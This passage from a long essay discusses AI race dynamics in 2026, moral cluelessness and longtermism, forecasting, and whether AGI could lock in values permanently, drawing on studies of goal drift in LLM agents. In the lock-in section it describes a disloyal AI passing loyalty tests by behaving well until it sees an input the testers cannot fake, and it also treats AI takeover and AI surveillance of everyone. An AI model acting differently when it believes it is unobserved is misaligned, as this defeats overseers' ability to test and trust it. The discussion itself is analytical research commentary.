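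If AI could do most of this work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to companies that didn't, and states that relied on human officials and soldiers would fall behind their rivals. Each replacement could make sense to whoever made it, just as planting a field did. People might remain fairly rich for a time, perhaps through shares or government payments, while a growing part of the economy served purposes that had nothing to do with them. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy.

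Governments could respond by taxing the AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues make some suggestions, such as measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, but stress that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

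In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that the scenario leaves out politics. He says it contains many feedback loops that make things worse and none that slow them down, and that society in it slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects the mere prospect of very powerful AI to cause major social conflict, which could divert or reverse its development long before people lost their influence.

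Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, but mostly to explain how AI would weaken them. Jedlička is right that people may resist earlier, while these methods still work. But resisting doesn't mean they will get to choose what happens. Foragers presumably resisted when farmers moved onto their land, and they mostly lost. Even if a country's citizens stopped AI from replacing human workers, their country would still have to compete with others that carried on.

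### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

Companies building the most advanced AI systems faced a small version of this problem in 2026. Many people in the industry said development was moving too fast, and each company had reason to fear falling behind if it slowed down alone.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It weakened the promise in February. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. We would expect this from Assadi's model, because a company that stops alone gives up its position without stopping anyone else.

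In July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They said the world still lacked the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, rather than asking their employers to stop.

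Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable, so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his hope that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two".

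The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Keeping them from the public would do little to slow a race that takes place inside the companies.

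Governments were less receptive. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. It had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that China couldn't overtake the United States during a slowdown. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police".

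Some critics doubted the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. A leading company can be right that a slowdown is necessary even if it benefits from one, but its rivals have good reason to examine the terms closely.

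Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that, in theory, any of the leading companies could have slowed down at any time. Anthropic slowed down slightly on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that it postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion from its share sale earlier in November.

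In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei proposed principles for a federal law, including compulsory audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI could surpass human intelligence and letting companies raise the limit as their safeguards improved. UA.News reported in the Chinese version of its article that they didn't explain what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An agreement to slow down might also be illegal, because competition law could treat it as a cartel. OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether it would be allowed.

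By early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). That is too little time to show that coordination will fail, since treaties usually take years. Anthropic's six-week delay is a real but small sacrifice. But a company in the lead can delay more easily than its pursuers can, much as a rich country can afford to restrict nuclear power, so the delay is little evidence of whether the whole industry could hold back for years.

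In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different objection to Anthropic's strategy, which is that building very powerful AI encourages the company's rivals to build it too. Anthropic hopes to start what it calls a race to the top, in which rivals copy its safety practices because these attract staff and customers. But to have that influence, it has to build very powerful AI itself.

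The fishers of Alanya could see each other's boats and enforce their own rules. Evaluators inside AI companies might be able to monitor what those companies do, but they couldn't make a rival stop, and Amodei now says that only a law can ensure that every company complies. An American law wouldn't bind companies in China. Binding them would require the last of his three steps, an agreement with authoritarian governments, which he acknowledges would be considerably harder to reach.

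## Can the far effects of an act be foreseen?

Even if every rival agreed to hold back, they would still have to know which acts lead to the future they want. Columbus had no idea what would follow from his voyage, and some philosophers think we are in the same position about nearly everything we do. They call this cluelessness, which means having no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total effects are good or bad.

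### Helping someone across the road

*The Cluelessness Objection*, an article on Utilitarianism.net, describes a hypothetical doctor who saved the life of a pregnant woman many centuries ago. The woman turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Anyone would have called the doctor's act good, and however careful, the doctor could not have foreseen where it would lead.

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this kind of ignorance to attack consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends on how good its consequences are. He argued that an adequate moral theory must be able to guide us, and that consequentialism can't if we have no idea what the long-term consequences of our acts will be. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares its title with Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, replies that distant consequences could matter even if nobody can track them.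 That may be enough to defend consequentialism, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to control the distant future.

Everyday acts raise the same problem. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, she and her helper reach every place at a slightly different time, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, lives a different life and has different descendants.

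G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart suggested that the effects of an act die away. Smart compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves thinks Moore and Smart are wrong, because the number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation.

We also cannot assume that the good and bad effects will cancel out. Suppose an act has many independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. The typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects, so it is about 10 units for a hundred effects and about 1,000 for a million. Most of the million effects cancel, but the remainder is far larger than the one unit of good the old lady got from reaching the other side.

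If Greaves is right, the effects of an act don't diminish over time, but they become harder to predict. She concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will have better consequences overall than another.

### Unknown effects that cancel in expectation

Greaves doesn't think this is a reason to stop helping people across the road. A sensible decision can rest on expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally probable story in which *not* helping her does. These possible effects cancel exactly in the expected value, though the actual effects almost certainly won't. That leaves only the foreseeable benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls cases like this simple cluelessness and regards them as harmless.

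Lenman had already rejected this reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can produce contradictory probabilities. If someone is about to take a book from a shelf you can't see, the chance that it is red is one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if the options are ten colours. Greaves replies that the principle can fail in some cases and hold in others. Almost everyone relies on it for a coin they know nothing about, and medical statisticians use a version of it when they interpret trials. The stories about the old lady come in matching pairs, so there is no dispute about how to divide the possibilities.

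This is a good defence of ordinary decency, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to control history, because people who rely on it are admitting that they don't know which future they are bringing about.

### Reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them

Greaves is more worried about what she calls complex cluelessness. Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because the nets prevent the deaths of young children, and there is fairly good evidence of how many. But saving children also affects the size of the population. Most of them will grow up and have children of their own, while lower child mortality may lead parents to have fewer. If the population grows, this might be good or bad on balance, and the effect could be larger than the direct benefit to the children. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's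 worry that health services paid for by foreigners may weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own.

These considerations don't come in matching pairs. The arguments that the world has too many people aren't simply the reverse of the arguments that it has too few, and an unresolved debate doesn't justify a probability of exactly one half.

Greaves tentatively explores the idea that a rational person in this position should keep the set of all probability estimates that the evidence doesn't rule out. Donating then has the higher expected value on some estimates, and keeping the money does on others. Under one rule she considers, an act is permissible unless some alternative does better on every estimate in the set. Both donating and not donating would pass, so their consequences would no longer determine what to do. She concedes that a simpler view may be correct, on which each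 of us must pick one estimate and act on it.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The distinction does look weak, since even helping a stranger might make both people a little kinder for the rest of the day, which is a systematic effect rather than a random one. But wherever the line is drawn, people who try to redirect history are dealing with a complex case, because they choose their acts for their systematic effects. Britain's abolitionists, for instance, weakened slavery and also gave European governments an excuse to colonise Africa.

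### What a lasting difference is worth if something may undo it

Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, separates two doubts about it. The first is that nothing we could do might improve the far future much, even if we knew everything. The second is that some acts may improve it, but we can't tell which.

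Tarsney finds the second doubt much more plausible. He suggests that someone with ordinary human powers who knew the exact chances of every outcome could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, and convince them by including enough new theorems and correct predictions. This may underrate the problem of competition, since leaders who believed the whole book would still be rivals, but it illustrates how much power knowledge alone could give.

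To see how much our ignorance matters, Tarsney models an act that puts the world in a better state than it would otherwise have been in. Random events can later undo the difference, either by ending the better state or by bringing it about in the world where nobody acted. For example, a constitution might fall, or another country might have adopted the same reform anyway. These events occur at a rate of r a year, like the hazard rate of an institution, so the chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt).

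Suppose the better state is worth a constant v a year. Its expected value in year t is v × e^(−rt), and adding up all the years gives

total expected value = ∫ v e^(−rt) dt = v/r

where the integral runs from now to infinity. If r is 0.001, or one chance in a thousand each year, the act is worth a thousand years of benefit. If r is 0.000001, it is worth a million years. By comparison, an effect that lasted only as long as Arbesman's average empire would be worth about 220 years.

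Tarsney then compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which he estimates would give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk that humanity will die out within a thousand years. He makes a deliberately pessimistic guess about how much the money could reduce that risk. Humanity will work about 10^16 hours over the next thousand years, and $1 million pays for about 20,000 of them. If all that work could reduce the risk by just one percentage point, $1 million would reduce it by about one in 50 trillion.

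Tarsney assumes that a surviving civilisation on Earth would produce 6 billion years of healthy life annually, about as much as he thinks it does now. Multiplying this by one in 50 trillion gives an expected benefit of 0.00012 healthy years annually. For 0.00012/r to exceed 10,000, r must be below 0.000000012, or about one in 83 million a year. He considers this threshold extremely demanding for a civilisation confined to one planet.

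The comparison changes if people settle other stars. Tarsney assumes they start in a thousand years, spread in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and average 300 million people per star. The volume they occupy grows with the cube of time, and the value of having survived grows at roughly the same rate. The integral of t³e^(−rt) from zero to infinity is 6/r⁴, so while this growth lasts, making r ten times smaller makes survival ten thousand times more valuable. Now r only has to be below about 0.000135, or one in 7,400 a year. Tarsney thinks it plausible but by no means obvious that the true rate is that low.

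The table gives his results as multiples of the value of the health programme.

| Yearly rate r | Years of constant benefit (1/r) | Value if people stay on Earth | Value if they settle other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |

Both thresholds depend on his pessimistic guess about how much the money could reduce the risk. If $1 million could reduce it by one in 10 billion, and the solar system eventually held a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, r would only need to be below 0.006, even if people never left the solar system.

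Nobody knows what r is. Tarsney is fairly confident that it is below 0.01 a year but sees no clear reason to rule out a rate so low that it would hardly matter over trillions of years. The persistence studies can't narrow this down, since they cover only a few centuries and most of them can't establish that the effects they report are real.

This uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one in a thousand chance that r is as low as one in a million. Multiplying the 47 million in the table by both chances still gives an expected value about 47 times that of the health programme.

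Tarsney concludes that his version of the challenge is serious but not fatal. He finds that people who are willing to maximise expected value should be longtermists, though perhaps on a scale of thousands or millions of years instead of trillions. But on some reasonable views of the world, this conclusion depends on a chain of assumptions whose combined probability is a billionth of a billionth or less. He worries that it is fanatical to base decisions on such tiny probabilities, and he knows of no agreed way to avoid doing so.

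Like Hanson's thousand-year fund, the bet gives the person who makes it practically no control over the outcome, even if it is a good bet, because the act has only one chance in 50 trillion of making a difference.

### The record of long-range forecasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence of how accurate forecasts of ten years or more have been. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to rely on its own forecasts. His main finding was that we can learn very little from the record of past forecasts.

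Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" would be available in 2000, which could mean a single universal vaccine or merely the wide use of several. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and researchers usually have no baseline for judging accuracy, so they can't distinguish skill from easy questions. Some forecasts were precise enough to check, such as one from 1980 that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, which was about 3% too high. Another, from 1972, was that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, when the actual level was about 370. Both quantities change smoothly, and selected examples don't show how often such forecasts succeed.

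The best evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s. In 2015 he and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years ahead beyond "the excruciatingly obvious" and occasional lucky hits. His experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance on forecasts five years ahead. Muehlhauser pointed out that their accuracy had not reached chance, and that the decline was smaller than he had assumed. He added that hardly any of Tetlock's ten-year forecasts, and none of the 25-year ones, had come due when Tetlock published his main results in 2005.

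In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The experts had estimated how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons and confirm it with a test explosion. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders.

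The score is the probability that a forecaster would rate a country where the event happened as riskier than one where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On nuclear weapons over 25 years, Tetlock and colleagues report 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for experts from other fields, and the specialists' lead grew as the forecasts reached further ahead. Borders were harder to forecast, with scores of 0.86 over five years and at least 0.75 over every period, and specialists did no better than the others.

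These scores are impressive for forecasts spanning a quarter of a century, and they count against the blanket claim that such forecasts are worthless. But the researchers deliberately asked about things that change slowly. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became nuclear powers in those years, and Pakistan was obviously a greater risk than Ireland. The score also measures only whether forecasters ranked countries in the right order, so their probabilities could all have been much too high. Tetlock and colleagues themselves list small samples, a crude test of expertise and a rushed schedule among the study's faults. They also found that the specialists' advantage would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before 2022.

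The forecasts were also about what would happen, whereas anyone hoping to control the future needs to know what difference an act would make. Checking that would require comparing the world after the act with the world without it, and only one of these ever exists. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that anyone could use to judge their accuracy. In 1997 Tetlock asked for some 100-year forecasts about nuclear war, but the last of those won't come due until 2097.

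### Popper on discoveries that nobody has made yet

Karl Popper argued that no improvement in forecasting could make the future course of history predictable, at least as far as new knowledge affects it. His reasoning in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no one can scientifically predict what people will discover in the future, because anyone who knew it now would already have made the discovery.

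In a speech in September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Twelve years later there were atomic bombs, which no statesman planning in 1900 for the century ahead could have taken into account. Tarsney observes that most of the threats to humanity's survival that worry people today were unimaginable a hundred years ago.

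Popper accepted that the argument leaves room for some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under certain conditions. People can also expect a discovery without knowing its content, as when a government funds a vaccine programme. Tetlock's experts could do well on nuclear weapons partly because scientists had already made the crucial discovery. If discovery ever ended, this source of surprise would end too. MacAskill thinks that society could reach such a point, which he calls technological maturity, and that AI might bring it much closer.

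Someone who can make corrections, like the pilot of Dennett's model aeroplane, also needs less foresight. Popper's argument therefore counts most against founders who fix every detail in advance, and less against those who leave behind people who can learn. Those people still have to notice that something has gone wrong while they can correct it, which is difficult if the harm takes two hundred years to appear.

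### Is extinction an exception?

Preventing human extinction seems to avoid most of these difficulties. We can't predict what people will invent in the year 5000, but we know they won't invent anything if humanity is extinct. Extinction also can't be reversed the way a law can be repealed. Tarsney therefore expects r to be lower for efforts to prevent extinction than for reforms of institutions or values, which later generations could undo, or could achieve themselves if we failed. Many longtermists also believe that the effects of everything else eventually fade or cancel out, and conclude that ensuring survival is the only worthwhile way to influence the far future.

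MacAskill disputes this in his Forethought essay. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at around 50%. These figures put the chance that nobody would replace us at about 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing extinction is only about a quarter as valuable as it first seemed.

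People who want to claim the full value must therefore judge that a human civilisation would be better than one built by another species or by aliens, which is the sort of prediction they said nobody could make. MacAskill makes a similar point about AI. If AI systems killed or disempowered humanity, they would probably build their own civilisation, so we can't call this a long-run disaster without comparing the value of their civilisation with ours. He sees no strong reason why someone could make that comparison but not compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China.

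His reply is strongest over very long periods. Tarsney assumes that the chance of a replacement for humanity appearing is at most one in a million each year, so the chance of one appearing within 100,000 years is less than 10%. Anyone concerned mainly with that period can still regard extinction as nearly final.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection, which Jebari and Adler (2025) try to answer in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*. People who think the danger of extinction is very high usually also claim that preventing it would be astronomically valuable. But if the danger stays high, humanity won't last long whatever we do now. Toby Ord estimates the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If the risk stayed at one in six each century, the chance of such a catastrophe within a thousand years would be 1 − (5/6)^10,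 or 84%.

If the risk to a civilisation stays constant and each century is equally valuable, removing all of this century's risk is worth no more than one extra century. At a risk of one in six a century, a civilisation that reaches the next century can expect to see six centuries, counting that one. Removing this century's risk adds a one-in-six chance of getting those six centuries, which is worth 1/6 × 6, or one century. If the risk were one in a hundred, removing it would add a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hundred centuries, which is also worth one century.

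The larger claims therefore require the risk to fall a long way and stay low. This assumption is known as the time of perils hypothesis, and Thorstad complains that hardly anyone has defended it with more than vague appeals to things like greater wisdom. Jebari and Adler offer a more definite mechanism. They argue that fear of nuclear weapons and states' desire for recognition will probably produce a world system of governance, anything from a voluntary union to a world state. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, on whom they draw, guesses that a world state will take about two hundred years. Such a system would make wars between great powers less likely, remove a motive for building dangerous weapons in a hurry, and help countries cooperate against pandemics.

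That is a reasonable argument that the risk would fall, but the hypothesis holds only if the risk becomes tiny and stays tiny. Jebari and Adler admit that it is hard to say how much the risk would fall, and they expect the system mainly to give people time to find other protections. Tarsney adds that new technology may bring new dangers as the old ones recede. If world governance cut Ord's figure tenfold, to one in sixty a century, and the risk then stayed there, humanity could expect to last about another 6,000 years.

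## Could advanced AI make lasting control possible?

Founders have mostly failed to control the distant future because they die, their successors want other things, and rivals interfere. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all these obstacles. They claim AGI would let people preserve a detailed record of almost any set of values without losing information. With enough investment, people could also build institutions out of AGI systems that would faithfully pursue those values until something outside stopped them. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could carry on for at least millions of years.

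### Why states have been unstable

The argument starts from four reasons why governments have fallen or changed course.

Foreigners can conquer a state, as Spanish conquistadors and their local allies did to the Aztec empire about a century after it was founded. They can also change a state without conquering it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. A government that covered the whole world would face no outside pressure of either kind.

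Rulers die, and Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators lose power before old age but the deaths of a few, such as Stalin and Mao, change a great deal. AGI systems wouldn't age, and if an assassin destroyed one copy, the others would keep running.

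New technology helps new values spread. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Inventions would stop having such effects at technological maturity, when nothing important was left to invent. They might stop earlier if one group became so dominant that no invention could help a weaker opponent overtake it.

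Finally, subjects rebel, often with the help of soldiers or police who join in or stand aside. If obedient machines replaced the soldiers and police, rebels would have no one in the security forces to win over and would face a far stronger opponent.

Finnveden and colleagues use this list, which they don't present as complete, to show that past upheaval is weak evidence about a world without its main causes. That is reasonable, but three of the four remedies require machines that stay loyal, so most of the argument depends on whether anyone could build them.

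### Storing a goal for a million years

Unlike a written constitution, a stored mind could answer questions that the founders never considered. It could be a whole-brain emulation, which is a detailed copy of a particular person's brain running on a computer, or an AGI system that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Later officials could start it up, describe a new dilemma and ask for a ruling.

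Keeping the record intact is the easiest part. Suppose a computer stores three copies of each bit, and each copy has a 1% chance of going wrong between checks. At each check, the computer takes the majority value and repairs any copy that disagrees. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies have failed, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. With five copies, it falls to about 0.001%, and each further pair of copies divides the risk by roughly thirty. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way, by having several machines perform each step and passing on the most common answer.

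This arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently, but a meteor that hits a computer damages every copy inside it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest spreading the copies across the world, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

### Keeping the machines loyal

Error correction prevents accidental changes to the data, but it doesn't prevent an AI system from changing its mind as it learns. Any system that acts in the world has to learn, and its values may not be separate from the rest of its thinking. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and ways of reasoning, so experience can alter them. The concepts that define a goal can also shift. For example, an AI that had to protect "democracy" might slowly come to mean something else by the word.

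*AGI and Lock-in* proposes to deal with this by going back to the stored originals. For an important or unfamiliar decision, the procedure would run roughly like this:

1. The institution starts up several fresh copies of the original mind, which have had no chance to drift.
2. It gives each copy a different summary of the case, with the evidence and arguments in a different order, because a ruling that depends on the order is suspect.
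3. The copies compare their conclusions, question each other's summaries and settle on a ruling.
4. The systems that do the everyday work follow the ruling. The institution resets them to a tested state as often as their jobs allow.
5. Systems that have to learn a lot over a long period work under supervisors that have learned less and can veto anything dangerous.

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of interpreting what they wrote.

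A disloyal system might pass tests of loyalty by behaving well until it saw something the testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody knew how to factorise. The institution could respond by supervising any system that received such an input, or by reading the system's internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices for this could eventually build AGI whose computations it could read well enough to detect disloyalty.

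If an argument kept changing its AI systems' views, the institution could keep them from considering it. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophy and technological progress. Some values might need this protection. If careful moral reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep very different values forever.

The plan also assumes that people can give an AGI the right goal. This is the alignment problem, which nobody has solved. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only an easier version. The systems don't need to be smarter than people, and they can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban faster rivals. Their values can also differ a little from the founders', since one imperfect handover may be better than thousands. If people can't solve even this version, Finnveden and colleagues think AI systems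 with other goals would probably end up ruling the world.

### Surviving disasters and enemies

Toby Ord puts the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse at about one in 10,000 this century. If the risk stayed the same each century, humanity would have about a 37% chance of avoiding such a disaster for a million years. A civilisation of machines should do better. Large asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, and machines could run on nuclear power until it cleared. Human diseases wouldn't affect them.

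Human enemies are harder to rule out. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance and can make as many loyal AI systems as it needs. It could then assign an AI to watch each person. When they wrote, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain has cost about $10 an hour. Watching eight billion people around the clock would therefore have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the size of the world economy, so the proposal depends on computing becoming much cheaper. The price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade in the past, and two more decades at that rate would cut the annual cost to about $20 trillion. They doubt that watching everyone would be necessary. It might be enough to stop people from building rival armies or weapons of mass destruction, and from leaving for space without permission.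 They are less sure about cyberattacks, which might do more damage in a world with centralised power.

Even an institution that controlled all its subjects would eventually run out of usable energy. It might also meet powerful aliens, though probably not for billions of years.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident in their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption, but less certain about alignment and drift. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't show they have found every source of drift. They also leave open whether people would want such stability. Perhaps hardly anyone would create an institution they couldn't later change, or perhaps most people would reach similar values after enough thought, which would make early choices matter less. They don't claim that stability would take great effort, either. If people stopped dying, technology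 stopped advancing, and anyone could give an AI any goal without making it less competitive, values might stabilize on their own.

### Stability without a world government

The institution in this argument rules the world, but MacAskill describes several ways values could persist without such an institution. A single country could use AGI to enforce its own constitution. Two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty, provided each could verify that all the military and police machines on both sides would obey it. Verifying this poses the same problem of trust that made jointly built machines a doubtful way to enforce treaties.

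He also expects people to design their successors. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose what those systems want. Parents may eventually be able to choose their children's values too. A dictator who could do this wouldn't need secret police, because the population would sincerely approve of the regime. Even without a dictator, a society that designed every new generation to share its morals could lose one of the main ways moral views have changed.

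People may also learn to modify their own beliefs and desires. A religious believer could choose to become incapable of doubt, and a party member could choose to become permanently loyal. Some of these changes would be self-protecting, since someone who chooses to want to obey a teacher, and to keep wanting to, will probably never undo the change. If people had to prove that they would never hold certain opinions, social pressure could spread the practice well beyond fanatics.

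Competition between independent powers could also weaken if territory became much easier to defend than to attack. MacAskill suggests this may be true of star systems. If so, whoever settled one first could keep it indefinitely, and the original distribution would shape everything that came later. The strongest groups at the time would get the most if systems were first come, first served, while the richest would if they were auctioned. Settlement could happen surprisingly soon after AI began to speed up technology. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output.

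Nobody has any evidence about wars between stars. On Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them, so a lasting defensive advantage probably requires technology to stop changing. Secure borders also wouldn't stop the settlers' aims from changing. All Souls College kept its property for almost six centuries but stopped doing what its founders wanted, and the same could happen in a star system unless its owners also kept their values from changing.

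### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

A government's hold on power could pass the point of no return long before anyone had the technology for permanent control. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make another twenty very likely, and then use the twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

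If each period is twice as long as the last, the first three add up to 70 years, the first ten to 10,230, and the first seventeen to about 1.3 million. The government's chance of lasting that long depends on how the probability meant by "very probably" changes over time. If it stays at 95%, the government has a 60% chance of completing ten periods and a 42% chance of completing seventeen. It will certainly fall eventually, because its yearly risk shrinks only roughly in inverse proportion to its age.

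If the leaders also halve the risk for each new period, starting from 10%, the chance of surviving them all is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

A government that starts with a one in ten chance of falling within a decade could have about an 81% chance of never falling, but only if the yearly risk drops by a factor of four from each period to the next. The records of states and constitutions show no such decline, so the case for escape velocity depends on AI making each period much safer than the one before.

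### Can an AI be given a goal and keep it?

Researchers have begun to test this on AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then used news stories and emails to push it towards the opposite goal, without ordering it to switch. They measured drift as the fall in the share of the budget that the model invested in companies that fit its assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure.

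All four models drifted. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the share of money going to profitable companies fell by 51 to 93 percentage points. Adding a few sentences that told the model profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions almost eliminated the drift.

In a harder version of the test, the model had to pursue profit for a while and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its main goal even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), though it was slightly slow to sell some of its old shares. Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that models drift more because they copy patterns in their own past behaviour than because the record is long. An institution that spent centuries gathering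 power before using it for its founders' purpose would face a much longer version of this test.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, which showed almost no drift under direct pressure. The researchers then had the new models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already led astray for 30 quarters. Several continued its mistakes, while others seemed to recognise the right goal but didn't fully act on it. In the hardest test, which began with 32 quarters of pursuing a temporary goal, most models invested new money correctly but kept the wrong shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered completely within ten quarters. A second simulation, in which the models prioritised emergency room patients, suggested that the effect varies a lot with the setting.

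This result is the most relevant to a plan in which one generation of machines hands over to the next. It supports restarting from a clean original, since a fresh copy has no bad history to imitate. But the fresh copy still has to learn what has happened, probably from records the drifting systems wrote.

Some drift may also be hard to recognise. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent that loses its goal from one that keeps the goal but loses track of what it refers to, and the two need different repairs. Supervisors can miss drift because it builds up from steps that each look reasonable. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to solve this by training a separate AI to detect and correct drift. Testers also have no accepted way to tell drift from sensible adaptation, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems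 In Military Command and Control* (2026). A military agent that changes its priorities after receiving new intelligence may be doing its job well or misreading its orders. An institution meant to last a million years would constantly have to judge which was happening.

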